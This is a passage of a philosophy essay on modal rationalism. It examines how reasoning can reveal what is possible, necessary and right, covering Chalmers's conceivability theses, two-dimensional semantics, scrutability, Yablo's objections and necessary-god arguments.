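# Modal rationalism and whether any sufficiently capable agent would know what is possible, what is necessary and what is right

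## Possibility, necessity and knowing them by reasoning

Modal rationalism is the view that reasoning alone can, in principle, settle what is possible and what is necessary. Facts about what could or must be the case are called modal facts. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2007) illustrate them in *The Epistemology of Modality*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their example, Mary wore her white dress to a party, which is an ordinary fact about how things are. Two modal facts are that she could have worn her red dress and that she could not have worn a dress that was red all over and green all over at the same time.

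Mary wore a white dress to the party, but everyone who knows her wardrobe knows that she could have worn the red one. Observation shows what happens, and it is not obvious how it could also show what might have happened instead, or what had to happen. A good deal of philosophy depends on how we know such things. Descartes argued from the premise that the mind could exist without the body to the conclusion that the two are distinct, and Berkeley held that nothing could exist unperceived. No experiment will settle either claim. The question also arises in arguments about artificial intelligence. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argued that a machine intelligent enough to work out the modal facts would work out the moral facts too.

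### What "could" and "must" mean

The word "cannot" has several meanings, and people can misunderstand each other when they use it differently. In a dialogue from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), Caesar says that he could have left the palace because the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra replies that he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her there. Both are right, because he means that nothing physically stopped him from leaving and she means that leaving would have been wrong. A detective who concludes that Fred cannot be the killer means something else, that the evidence rules Fred out. More evidence might change that conclusion, but even if it doesn't, Fred could have been the killer in the sense that history could have gone that way.

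A simple test separates Cleopatra's sense from necessity proper. Whatever is necessary is true; in symbols, □p → p, where the box stands for "necessarily". Obligation fails this test, because Caesar can have a duty to stay and leave anyway. So "you must keep your promises" does not state a necessity in the sense that matters here, even though it contains the word "must". (Whether the moral principle behind it holds necessarily is a separate matter.)

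Three kinds of possibility do not depend on what anyone knows. A statement is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. It is necessary in either sense if it follows from the corresponding laws. Metaphysical possibility is harder to define. It covers what could have been the case in the widest sense that does not depend on anyone's knowledge, including what could have happened under other laws of nature. Some philosophers define it as consistency with the laws of metaphysics, but then the main difficulty is saying what those laws are.

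A spaceship that overtook a beam of light would break a law of nature, so its flight is physically impossible. Many philosophers think the laws could have been different, and if they are right, the flight is metaphysically possible. It is also logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction.

Mary's red and green dress, by contrast, would be impossible even if the laws of nature were different, which makes it metaphysically impossible. But it is not logically impossible, at least on a strict understanding of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives a test that shows why. Replacing "vixen" with "female fox" in "all vixens are female" produces a truth of pure logic: whatever is female and a fox is female. No such exchange of synonyms turns "nothing is red and green all over" into a truth of pure logic.

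On the usual view, everything physically possible is metaphysically possible, and everything metaphysically possible is logically possible. Conversely, whatever is logically necessary is also metaphysically and physically necessary. Sydney Shoemaker held instead that metaphysical and physical possibility coincide. On that view, it is hard to see how reasoning alone could establish what is possible, since nobody discovers the laws of nature that way. David Chalmers, the best-known modal rationalist, equates metaphysical possibility with logical possibility. That requires a broader notion of logic, on which the red and green dress already counts as logically impossible, but it puts all of metaphysical possibility at least potentially within the reach of reasoning. Graham Priest doubts that there is a distinct metaphysical kind of possibility.

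### Possible worlds

Most of this literature describes possibility and necessity in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* opens with the example of Anne, who is working at her desk while her husband talks on the phone in the next room. Her situation is part of a larger one in the house, which is part of a larger one in the city, and so on until nothing remains to include. That all-inclusive situation is the actual world. A possible world is a way that everything could have been, down to the last detail. A statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world, possible if it is true in at least one, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others.

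An example from the same article shows why the device is useful. John's only pets are two dogs, so it is true both that all John's dogs are mammals and that all John's pets are mammals. The statement about his dogs is true in every world, but the statement about his pets is false in any world where he keeps a canary. No amount of examining John's actual animals would reveal this difference.

Talk of worlds also shows that a statement is possible exactly when its negation is not necessary (◇p means ¬□¬p). Someone who knew every necessary truth, and knew that there were no others, would therefore also know every possibility. They would need to know that there were no others because someone who has looked for a proof that something is impossible, and has not found one, does not yet know that it is possible.

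None of this commits anyone to the existence of other worlds. Someone who says that John keeps a canary in some possible world may mean only that he could have kept one. David Lewis did believe in other worlds. He thought they were concrete universes, as real as this one but cut off from it in space and time, and that "actual" works like "here", referring to whichever world the speaker is in. Most philosophers disagree with him, and other accounts treat possible worlds as abstract objects or as recombinations of the ingredients of this world. Bricker observes in *Concrete Possible Worlds* that philosophers largely agree that talk of possible worlds is useful but disagree about how to interpret it.

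### Reasoning, observation and necessity

A truth is a priori if someone could know it by reasoning, without support from observation, and a posteriori if knowing it takes observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* gives the example that all bachelors are unmarried, which is a priori. If it were true that all bachelors are untidy, that would be a posteriori, because knowing it would require observing many bachelors or hearing from someone who had. Experience that a person needs only to understand a statement, such as learning what a bachelor is, does not stop the statement from being a priori.

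The definition ignores limits of memory, time and skill. The a priori truths are those that a reasoner without such limits could establish with no evidence about the world. A theorem may therefore be a priori even if its proof would fill a library and no one will read it. It also does not matter how a particular person came to believe the theorem, so a pupil who accepts it on her teacher's word has an empirical belief in an a priori truth.

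Even careful reasoning can lead to a false belief. Kant thought we can know a priori that every event has a cause, and perhaps he had good a priori grounds for thinking so, but many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random.

A truth is necessary if it could not have been false, which seems to have nothing to do with how anyone finds out that it is true. Kant nonetheless held that the necessary and the a priori coincide, and an attractive argument supports him. Suppose that all information about the world is information about which possible world is the actual one. Someone who sees rain through the window can rule out all the worlds in which the weather is fine. Without any evidence, a person can rule out no worlds, and so can be certain only of what holds in all of them. It follows that the a priori truths are just the necessary truths.

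That argument depends on its first step, which many philosophers gave up because of Saul Kripke's work in the 1970s. Some truths, such as that gold has atomic number 79, seem to be both necessary and discoverable only by observation. Other truths seem to be knowable without observation but not necessary. Gareth Evans imagined introducing the name "Julius" for whoever in fact invented the zip. A speaker who does this needs no research to know that Julius, if he existed, invented the zip. But this is not a necessary truth, since Julius might have chosen other work and never invented it.

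Modal rationalists mostly accept cases like gold, so they qualify their view. They hold that what is possible and what is necessary can in principle be known a priori, given the relevant non-modal facts when a claim uses words such as "gold" or "water". Chemists have to supply gold's atomic number, but rationalists contend that no further observation is then needed to see that gold could not have had a different one.

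### Getting in and getting around

Anand Vaidya and Michael Wallner split the question of how anyone knows modal facts into two questions, and Mallozzi and colleagues organise their survey around them. The access question is how people come to have any modal knowledge without relying on modal premises. The navigation question is how someone who already knows about one kind of possibility or necessity can come to know about another.

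Moving a couch illustrates the second. A woman knows that she can get it to the other side of the room, given her strength and the state of the floor. This is practical possibility, which is narrower even than physical possibility. She can then conclude that the couch's being on the other side is metaphysically possible, since whatever is practically possible is also metaphysically possible. The step looks trivial, but she may need to know that principle to take it. If so, the access question returns, because her knowledge of the principle would also be modal knowledge and we would have to explain how she has it.

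Inferring in the opposite direction, from a wider kind of possibility to a narrower one, is much riskier. The red and green dress is impossible even though it passes the strict test of logic. A rationalist makes this kind of inference when she concludes that a situation could have obtained because it involves no contradiction, or because one can coherently conceive of it. She owes some reason for thinking that whatever is possible in the wider sense is also possible in the narrower one.

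### Three claims about capable agents

Asking what a "sufficiently capable" agent would know requires specifying the relevant capability. Procedural rationality is reasoning well by standards, such as consistency and attention to evidence, that favour no particular starting beliefs. An agent with bizarre starting beliefs can be as procedurally rational as any other, provided that those beliefs are consistent and the agent handles evidence properly.

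Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, which may require the right starting beliefs. In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) gives three possible signs of it: accepting basic rules of inference, expecting the future to resemble the past, and treating the badness of pain as a provisional starting point in ethics.

The idea that rationality consists in responding to reasons has had what Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, call a turbulent history, so calling this responsiveness "substantive rationality" is open to dispute. It is still different from reasoning well in the procedural sense. If "capable" includes substantive rationality, capable agents get things right almost by definition. The interesting claims are about agents who reason superbly in the procedural sense.

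We can now distinguish three claims. The first is that each modal truth is knowable in principle, meaning that at least one possible reasoner could know it. The second is that every sufficiently capable agent would know each modal truth. The third is that an agent able to find out what is possible and necessary could find out what is right in the same way.

Someone might hold all three because, if a truth needs no support from observation, an agent seems to need only the power to think in order to find it, and a sufficiently capable agent has plenty of that. Some moral truths look like truths of this kind. "Torturing children just for the fun of it is wrong" is as good a candidate for a priori knowledge as "no object can be red and green all over", and neither is a truth of pure logic. An agent that can know one of them just by thinking about it can presumably know the other in the same way.

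But the bolder claims do not follow from the modest one. The fact that some possible reasoner could know a truth does not show that every capable reasoner would, even setting aside any limits on what a single agent can know. A student can fully understand a mathematical statement, think about it for a week and never see that it is true. On one common account of a priori knowledge, understanding is all a person needs beforehand to have the insight, but it does not guarantee the insight. An agent can also have excellent reasons for a true belief and still lack knowledge, because they hold the belief on other grounds. In one example from philosophy, Vlad has every reason to think that there are no vampires, but believes he is safe from them only because he eats so much garlic.

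The step to morality needs its own support. It assumes that there are moral truths to know, which some philosophers deny. Chappell accepts that there are such truths and that people can know them, but he denies that intelligence guarantees this knowledge. He describes two logically omniscient agents who make no mistakes in reasoning and still disagree about morality because they started from different assumptions. On his view, the agent with the right starting assumptions may well have moral knowledge, and no neutral test of reasoning would identify that agent.

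## Ideal conceivability as a guide to possibility

Rationalists who infer that something is possible because they can coherently conceive of it need a reason to trust that inference, since people often seem to conceive of impossible things. David Chalmers defended the inference in detail in 2002. He distinguishes several senses of "conceivable" and argues that the familiar counterexamples work only against some of them. He claims that in one carefully specified sense, whatever is conceivable is possible.

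Other philosophers claim less for conceivability. As Mallozzi and colleagues explain, Stephen Yablo compares conceiving with seeing, since both give a person some justification for a belief that can still be wrong. Chalmers needs a stronger claim, because in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* he reasons from what we can know or conceive to what is possible, and from there to what the world contains. If conceivability were only a usually reliable guide, a materialist could always reply that this case was an exception.

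### Prima facie and ideal conceivability

A statement is prima facie conceivable for someone if, after some thought, it seems to them to pass the test of conceivability being used. It is ideally conceivable if it passes the test and no better reasoning would overturn that result.

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates how a statement can be prima facie conceivable but impossible. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859. As stated in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026), the hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. For more than 160 years, nobody could rule out either the hypothesis or its negation. Both were therefore prima facie conceivable, if the test is whether reasoning rules a statement out. But on the usual view, a mathematical statement is true in every possible world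 or in none, so one of the two was impossible all along.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the negation of the hypothesis was never ideally conceivable, even in 1859, though it seemed conceivable to people who did not have the proof.

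The word "ideal" sets aside limits of time and memory, which matter when a proof is very long. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Someone who believes the theorem because computers accepted the proof is like the pupil who takes her teacher's word, but a reasoner with enough memory and patience could go through the lines herself.

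Chalmers avoids defining ideal conceivability by what a perfect reasoner would find, since there may be no best possible reasoner. He requires only that some possible reasoner have a justification that better reasoning would not defeat. He also insists that "better reasoning" must not just mean reasoning that gets possibility right, because that would make the link between conceivability and possibility true by definition and therefore useless.

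### Negative and positive conceivability

In the Riemann case, the question was whether reasoning could rule a statement out. A statement is negatively conceivable if reasoning cannot rule it out. This standard is easy to meet, at least for reasoners like us, because we may fail to rule a statement out merely through ignorance.

Positive conceivability is more demanding, because one has to imagine a situation in enough detail to see, on reflection, that the statement is true in it. It must also be possible to keep adding details without reaching a contradiction. This doesn't require a mental picture. To imagine Germany winning the Second World War, a person might think of certain armies winning certain battles and then overrunning the Allied forces in Europe. One can even imagine an invisible being that has no effect on anyone's senses, though there is nothing to picture.

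Someone in 2025 could have imagined a press conference at which mathematicians announced a zero off the critical line, but this would not have been positively conceiving that the Riemann hypothesis is false. Mathematicians can be mistaken, and nothing in the imagined scene makes the hypothesis false. A moment's thought is enough to see this, and Chalmers thinks the same is true of most apparent cases of positively conceiving the impossible.

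The contradiction in a puzzle that goes back to José Benardete takes slightly longer to find. There is one grim reaper for every positive integer. The first will kill you at 1 p.m. if you are still alive, the second at 12:30, the third at 12:15, and so on, ever closer to noon. You are alive just before noon, and only a reaper can kill you. Each reaper is easy to imagine, and we seem able to imagine them all together. Yet you cannot survive to any moment after noon, because some reaper was due to kill you before then. And no reaper can kill you, because the reaper with the next higher number would have done so first. The description is contradictory, so it is not ideally conceivable.

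Impossible situations that survive long and careful reflection are rarer. Frege's theory of sets may be an example. He had good a priori grounds for it, which held up until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. Chalmers concludes that if a positive conception has survived thorough criticism, it is an extremely good guide to possibility, even for people who cannot reason ideally.

Anything positively conceivable is also negatively conceivable, because reasoning cannot rule out a situation that someone can coherently imagine in full. It is much less clear whether the converse holds.

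### Kripke's necessary truths

More reasoning would correct every mistake about possibility discussed so far. Saul Kripke's examples are more troubling because they involve mistakes that reasoning alone would not correct.

"Hesperus" is a name for a bright body seen in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" is a name for one seen in the morning. Astronomers discovered that both are the planet Venus. Kripke argued that names are rigid, meaning that a name picks out the same object in every possible world where that object exists. If he is right, there is no world in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus, because Venus would then not be itself. The identity is necessary, but a stargazer who had never heard of the discovery could think about it forever without finding a contradiction in its denial. Her conception seems as ideal as any could be, yet what she conceives is apparently impossible.

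Mallozzi and colleagues set out Kripke's account of how we know such necessities as an inference:

1. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then necessarily Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
3. Therefore, necessarily Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Kripke held that we know by philosophical analysis that if Hesperus is Phosphorus, then it is necessarily Phosphorus. Astronomers discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus, which is not itself a modal claim. The conditional is informative because the same pattern fails for other facts (if it is raining, it does not follow that it is necessarily raining), and rationalists stress that we know the conditional a priori. Similarly, chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and we know by analysis that if it is, it could not have been anything else.

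The inference explains how people know that the identity is necessary, but not what the stargazer was conceiving of. In *Textbook Kripkeanism & the Open Texture of Concepts*, Yablo (1998) describes the lesson that many readers drew from Kripke. The bad news is that people can conceive of something impossible, but the good news is that whenever they do, they have mistaken a closely related, genuine possibility for it. The stargazer is right that the bright object in the evening sky might have been different from the one in the morning sky, but wrong to describe this as a possibility that Hesperus is not Phosphorus.

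Yablo himself doesn't accept the good news, mainly because of statements about beings that exist necessarily if they exist at all. Still, Kripke's work is an odd basis for rejecting conceivability in general. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, points out that Kripke's own argument against physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical, presupposes that conceivability is still the best available indicator of metaphysical possibility.

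A more radical reply denies Kripke's examples. The thesis *Conceivability, Apriority and Modality* argues that there are no genuine necessary truths that can be known only through observation. Chalmers accepts the examples and tries to show that they don't undermine ideal conceivability as a guide to possibility.

### Two ways of considering a world

Chalmers uses two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which a statement can be true or false of a possible world in two ways. For example, a world could be just like ours except that the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Is water H₂O in that world?

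We can consider a world whose lakes contain XYZ as actual, as a way things might turn out to be. If chemists announced tomorrow that every earlier analysis was wrong and the lakes had contained XYZ all along, we would have to conclude that water is XYZ and not H₂O. We can also consider the same world as counterfactual, as a way things might have been but are not. We then hold fixed that our lakes contain H₂O and ask what would have been the case if they had contained XYZ. According to Kripke, they would have contained something that looked and tasted like water but was not water.

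A statement's primary intension gives its truth value in each world considered as actual, and its secondary intension gives its truth value in each world considered as counterfactual.

| Statement | Our world | XYZ world as actual (primary intension) | XYZ world as counterfactual (secondary intension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water is H₂O | true | false | true |
| Water is not H₂O | false | true | false |
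| The clear liquid in the lakes is H₂O | true | false | false |

The last two columns describe the same XYZ world and differ only in how we apply the word "water" to it. In the counterfactual case, the word still refers to the stuff in our own lakes. The phrase "the clear liquid in the lakes" is not tied to that stuff, so its row is the same in both columns. Chalmers calls such vocabulary semantically neutral.

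The primary intension of a statement S is true in a world W when S is true in W considered as actual, meaning it is a priori that, if W is actual, then S. Ordinary speakers make judgements like this without any theory. Someone who doesn't know who Jack the Ripper was can still see that if Prince Albert Victor committed the Ripper murders, then he was Jack the Ripper.

Chalmers's third distinction is between primary and secondary conceivability. A statement is primarily conceivable if one can conceive that it is actually the case, and secondarily conceivable if one can conceive that it might have been the case. It is primarily possible if it is true in some world considered as actual, and secondarily possible if it is true in some world considered as counterfactual. "Water is not H₂O" is primarily conceivable and primarily possible, because the XYZ world makes it true, but it is not secondarily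 possible. A person who conceives of it has found a real possible world, and goes wrong only if she infers that water could have been something else. Chalmers argues that all Kripke's examples work like this. They are counterexamples to the inference from primary conceivability to secondary possibility, which nobody should have expected to hold, but not to the inference from primary conceivability to primary possibility.

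Mallozzi and colleagues raise the worry that this yields too little. When philosophers say that something is metaphysically possible, they usually mean that it is secondarily possible, and reasoning alone can establish that only where the two intensions coincide. The worry is fair if rationalism must do without empirical information, but the qualified view allows some. A reasoner who is told that water is H₂O can use Kripke's conditional to infer that water is necessarily H₂O.

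A more serious question is why we should believe that the XYZ world, or any other coherently imaginable world, is really possible. Richard Chappell's *Chapter Two [draft]* (2006), from his thesis, describes the central claim of modal rationalism as "for every conceptually coherent scenario, there is a possible world to match", and treats the dispute as one about how many spaces of worlds we need. Everyone can accept a space of coherent scenarios, each a complete story about the world that reasoning does not rule out. The rationalist identifies these scenarios with the possible worlds. The opponent needs a second, narrower space, containing only the scenarios that could really have obtained. If the opponent is right, there are strong necessities, which are statements true in every possible world considered as actual although their falsity is ideally conceivable. For example, some theists believe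 in a necessary God whose existence no reasoning could establish.

Chappell thinks the main argument for a single space of possible worlds is that we have no reason to believe in a second, narrower one. Chalmers supports this argument by looking at what philosophers use possible worlds for. A physicist who wonders whether the law of gravity might have a different constant is reasoning about coherent alternatives. We need those alternatives to make sense of her thinking even if the actual laws turn out to be necessary, so we need the wide space that includes them anyway. Together with two-dimensional semantics and facts from chemistry, that space also accounts for Kripke's necessities, which seems to leave nothing for a narrower space to explain. This argument from economy does not show that strong necessities are incoherent, but it puts the burden on those who believe in them to produce a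 convincing case.

### Scrutability

The claim defended so far is what Chalmers calls weak modal rationalism, the claim that whatever is ideally positively conceivable is possible. Strong modal rationalism is the claim that whatever is ideally negatively conceivable is possible. Here and below, "conceivable" and "possible" mean primarily conceivable and primarily possible.

The difference matters a good deal for what a capable agent could know. Suppose a statement is true in every world considered as actual, so that its negation is impossible. Under strong modal rationalism, the negation is not even negatively conceivable, which means that reasoning can rule it out and the statement is a priori. Reasoning can therefore establish every necessary truth of this sort. Weak modal rationalism implies only that nobody could coherently imagine a situation in which the statement is false, and an agent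 might be unable to imagine such a situation but still be unable to prove the statement.

To get from the weak claim to the strong one, a rationalist has to deal with statements that reasoning cannot rule out but that no imaginable situation makes true. Such statements may arise from truths that reasoning cannot settle even when we know everything else. Scrutability is the thesis that there are no such truths. If D is a complete enough description of the world and S is any truth, then the conditional "if D, then S" is a priori.

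The condition is that someone could know that S follows from D. It might seem simpler to require that whoever knows D could come to know S, but some truths cannot be known by a particular person. Suppose there is a coin under the sofa and Ann does not know it. Ann cannot know both of these facts together, because learning about the coin would make the second one false. Their conjunction may still follow from D, and Ann can know that it does.

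If D listed all truths, the thesis would be trivial, so Chalmers works with a more limited base called PQTI, which he developed with Frank Jackson. P is the complete physical truth, down to the particles and the laws that govern them. Q is the truth about experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a toothache. I is the indexical information about who and when one is, which is needed because a reader could not learn from a map of the whole universe whether she was in Australia or the United States. T is a "that's all" clause, which rules out anything extra, such as ghosts. Chalmers argues that a reasoner given all this could work out that there is water in a particular swimming pool, because she would know the liquid's composition, how it behaves and looks, and where it is in relation to her, and nothing more could bear on the question.

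Some truths may not follow so easily from complete information. On one theory of vagueness, an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and no one can know what it is. Complete information about a man's scalp would then not settle whether he is bald. We couldn't imagine a different scene for each answer, yet one answer is impossible if the number of hairs determines whether he is bald. Chalmers replies that this theory is widely thought implausible, perhaps because it makes baldness inscrutable. Some statements of higher mathematics are a more serious problem, and so are moral claims on some views of them.

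Metaphysics supplies further possible counterexamples to scrutability, such as the question of whether any two objects together make up a third. For each disputed question, Chalmers says a defender of scrutability can reply that more reflection would settle it, that both answers are imaginable and the base needs extending, or that there is no fact of the matter. At least one of these replies is plausible in most cases. But with three replies available, it is hard to say what a clear counterexample would look like, so the absence of one is weaker evidence than it seems. Chalmers's positive argument, which he does not regard as a proof, is that everything we know comes from perception or reflection, and PQTI already contains or implies whatever we could learn from perception.

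### Yablo's objections

In *Modal Rationalism & Logical Empiricism*, Yablo suspects that scrutability revives a discredited idea. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, thought that the meaning of a theoretical statement determines which observations would entitle someone to assert it. W. V. Quine objected that any observation can count for or against any statement, depending on what else one believes, and that the choice between theories also depends on simplicity and on how reluctant we are to change our minds. Yablo argues that the scrutability conditionals, which lead from a low-level description of the world to everything else, look very much like Carnap's rules for asserting theoretical statements.

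Chalmers answers that Quine's point is about the limits of observation. Two theories can agree about everything that anyone will ever observe and still disagree about particles, but P contains the truth about the particles. Yablo anticipates a reply like this, and it does not remove his worry. Even someone with all the low-level facts may have to judge which way of applying the word "water" or "belief" is simplest or least arbitrary, and in the end what it is most reasonable to say. People who fully understand the word "reasonable" disagree about what is reasonable to say, so their understanding of words does not seem to settle the matter.

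Yablo gives the example of two people who agree that, in some world, the events that look like pain always occur together with the firing of certain nerve fibres. One dislikes multiplying entities and concludes that pain is the firing, while the other concludes that they are two things that occur together. If the meaning of "pain" decided the question, these people would have to mean different things by it. But the philosophers who argued about this in the 1950s thought they were all talking about pain. And if we count such verdicts as part of meaning, a physicalist can declare that it follows from what she means by "pain" that a physical duplicate of our world contains it, and the conceivability argument against physicalism would have no force against her.

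Chalmers replies that Yablo misunderstands how people know these conditionals. He argues that this knowledge usually takes substantive reasoning as well as an understanding of the words, and that people who share a concept can reason well or badly with it. A conditional can also be a priori without following from a list of explicit rules. When careful reasoning leaves a question open and people settle it for practical reasons, he thinks the statement had no definite truth value until they made the word's meaning more precise.

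This deals with the complaint that rationalists pack too much into meaning, but it leaves a difficulty about capable agents. Two agents who weigh simplicity differently might reach different verdicts from the same complete description, even if both are consistent and neither ignores evidence. Chalmers can say that one of them is reasoning less well, or that the disputed statement is indeterminate. If he says the first, then good reasoning includes giving simplicity the right weight, which may require more than procedural rationality. Scrutability could then be true even though some procedurally excellent reasoners would draw the wrong conclusions from PQTI.

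Yablo has another objection, about concepts that depend on how things strike us. His best-known example comes from *Coulda, woulda, shoulda* (2002). He suggests that a figure is oval if its shape would strike us as egg-shaped. A "cassini" is a figure that satisfies a certain equation, and nobody can tell from the equation alone, without looking at one, that cassinis are ovals. Yet Yablo denies that there is any world, considered as actual, in which they are not ovals. With sharper eyesight we might have noticed how far the figure departs from the shape of an egg, but in his view it would still have turned out to be oval.

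A reasoner given PQTI does not need to see anything for herself, because Q includes how things look to people. As for the worlds, Chalmers rejects Yablo's test of what would have turned out to be the case and considers instead what follows a priori if a given world is actual. In some world, cassinis do not look egg-shaped to us. Given Yablo's account of the word "oval", it is a priori that if that world is actual, cassinis are not ovals, so the statement that they are ovals fails there. *Are There A Posteriori Conceptual Necessities?* makes a different criticism. Even a person who had fully mastered both concepts would still need to look, so it is doubtful that the concepts alone make the statement necessary.

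### Pure modal rationalism

Even if every truth is scrutable, some statements may describe things that no one could imagine. We cannot imagine seeing colours that vary in twelve dimensions because we lack the experiences, but other creatures might have them. A feature that no possible creature could positively conceive would be different. The statement "The world has features that no one could conceive" is hard to rule out by reasoning, yet no conceivable situation makes it true. Chalmers calls such a statement an open inconceivability.

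Pure modal rationalism is the claim that positive conceivability, negative conceivability and possibility coincide. Chalmers shows that it is equivalent to the combination of weak modal rationalism, generalised scrutability and the absence of open inconceivabilities.

For this result, call a description complete if it is positively conceivable and already implies anything that one could coherently imagine adding to it. Generalised scrutability is the thesis that every complete description, of any world and not only of ours, settles every question about that world. An open inconceivability is a statement that reasoning does not rule out even though every complete description implies that it is false. (Chalmers adds some machinery for indeterminate statements, which the argument can do without here.)

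Whatever is positively conceivable (ideally imaginable) or possible is also negatively conceivable, meaning that ideal reasoning does not rule it out. Weak modal rationalism adds that whatever is positively conceivable is possible. The three notions then coincide if and only if whatever is negatively conceivable is also positively conceivable. This holds exactly when generalised scrutability is true and there are no open inconceivabilities.

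Suppose both of those hold and reasoning does not rule out a statement S. Since S is not an open inconceivability, at least one complete description D does not imply that S is false. By generalised scrutability, D settles whether S is true, so D implies S. Anyone who coherently imagines the situation D describes has therefore imagined a situation in which S is true, so S is positively conceivable.

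Now assume instead that everything negatively conceivable is positively conceivable. Suppose a complete description D left some statement F open. Reasoning would then rule out neither D with F nor D with not-F, so both combinations would be positively conceivable. But a complete description implies anything we can coherently imagine adding to it, so D would imply both F and not-F, which no coherent description can do. So D leaves no statement open, and generalised scrutability is true. If reasoning does not rule out a statement S, then S is also positively conceivable. If we can always fill in a coherently imagined situation completely, some complete description implies S, so S is not an open inconceivability.

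Chalmers compares the resulting picture to a telescope, with possibilities as the stars. Weak modal rationalism guarantees that everything we see through it is a star, the absence of open inconceivabilities means that no star is hidden, and scrutability lets us know exactly what each one contains.

Of the three parts, he is most confident that there are no strong necessities, reasonably confident of scrutability and unsure about open inconceivabilities. His doubt about the last does not automatically extend to strong modal rationalism, because an unimaginable feature that reasoning cannot rule out would be a counterexample only if it were impossible.

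Chappell identifies a further assumption that an agent would rely on even if the pure view were true. To know which scenarios there are, the agent must be able to tell which statements are a priori and which are not, but failing to find a proof does not show that there is none.

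## Necessary truths that no reasoning could reveal

Weak modal rationalism holds that every situation that anyone could coherently imagine in full is possible, so a single exception would refute it. A strong necessity would provide one, because it would be true in every possible world even though a perfect reasoner could coherently imagine in full a situation in which it is false. She would wrongly conclude that the situation is possible, and more thought would not help her, since her reasoning is already perfect.

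Facts about the actual world might not help her either. Someone who learns that water is H₂O can work out that it is necessarily H₂O. Chalmers, in *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, proposes that for every necessity S we learn of through observation, there is likewise some non-modal truth D such that "if D, then necessarily S" is a priori. He allows that believers in strong necessities may disagree. Suppose an omniscient being exists in every possible world, though reasoning cannot show it. A reasoner could learn that our world contains such a being and still be unable to tell whether a world without one is possible.

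Some candidates would refute only strong modal rationalism. One is the continuum hypothesis, according to which no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. If it is true but no possible reasoner could establish it, then its negation is negatively conceivable but impossible, and strong modal rationalism is false. Weak modal rationalism could still be true, because nobody can imagine a situation that would make the hypothesis false. Chalmers counts this among the most serious challenges to the strong view, although he doubts that the hypothesis is definitely true or false. The candidates from theology, physics and the philosophy of mind would also threaten the weak view, since in each case people do seem able to imagine the situation that is supposed to be impossible.

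### A god who exists in every world

Many theists think that God exists in every possible world. They reason that a being who existed only by luck would be less than perfect. Some of them also accept that reasoning alone cannot prove God's existence and that the idea of a world without God is coherent. If they are right about all of this, "there is an omniscient being" is a strong necessity. The treatment that worked for water does not work here, because "omniscient" applies to the same beings whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual. There is therefore no related possibility that the atheist could be misdescribing.

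Chalmers replies that the arguments for a necessary god rest on very contentious premises. If reasoning cannot establish that a god exists, he says, we should conclude that the god exists contingently or not at all. This will not persuade the theist, since it assumes the link between conceivability and possibility that the theist rejects. But he also suggests a better defence of a necessary god, arguing that a world without one is not really conceivable.

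Stephen Yablo found a way to use the case against rationalists without assuming that any god exists. Let G be "there is an omniscient being". A simple version of the argument runs as follows:

1. It is conceivable that necessarily G.
2. It is conceivable that not G.
3. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
4. So it is possible that necessarily G (◇□G), and it is possible that not G (◇¬G).

In S5, the system of modal logic that philosophers usually apply to metaphysical possibility, the two halves of line 4 contradict each other. The distinctive principle of S5 is that whatever is possible is necessarily possible (◇p → □◇p). So if not-G is possible, it is possible from the standpoint of every world. It follows that if not-G is impossible from the standpoint of even one world, it is impossible. Since not-G is impossible exactly when G is necessary, this means that if G is possibly necessary,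 G is necessary (◇□G → □G). The first half of line 4 therefore implies □G, while the second half, ◇¬G, is equivalent to ¬□G.

We can think of all worlds as sharing a single list of possible worlds. If it is true in any world that every world on the list contains an omniscient being, then every world on the list contains one, including ours.

The rationalist has to give something up. Chalmers thinks rejecting S5 is unpromising. He thinks it is defensible to restrict premise 3 to claims about what worlds contain, excluding claims that include "possibly" or "necessarily", but he prefers to deny premise 1. It is easy to imagine a world without an omniscient being, such as a world containing only a single particle. Conceiving of a necessary god takes much more. One has to conceive of an omniscient being and also conceive that every possible world contains one, even though the single-particle world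 is easy to imagine, and this in effect means conceiving that modal rationalism is false.

People who say they can conceive of a necessary god may only have failed to find a contradiction in the idea. Before the proof of November 2026, mathematicians had found no contradiction in either the Riemann hypothesis or its negation, although the negation was impossible all along. Failing to find a contradiction is especially weak evidence of possibility when a claim is about all possible worlds, because there is no single situation we could imagine and check.

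A theist can accept S5 but conclude instead that the godless world only seemed conceivable, and S5 does not settle which conclusion is right. Chalmers's choice also commits him to holding that modal rationalism is itself a priori, though far from obvious. If its falsity were ideally conceivable, then by his own principle its falsity would be possible. But such a principle is necessarily true if it is true at all, so modal rationalism would be false. He therefore needs an argument for it that does not rest on particular cases.

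### Laws that hold in every world

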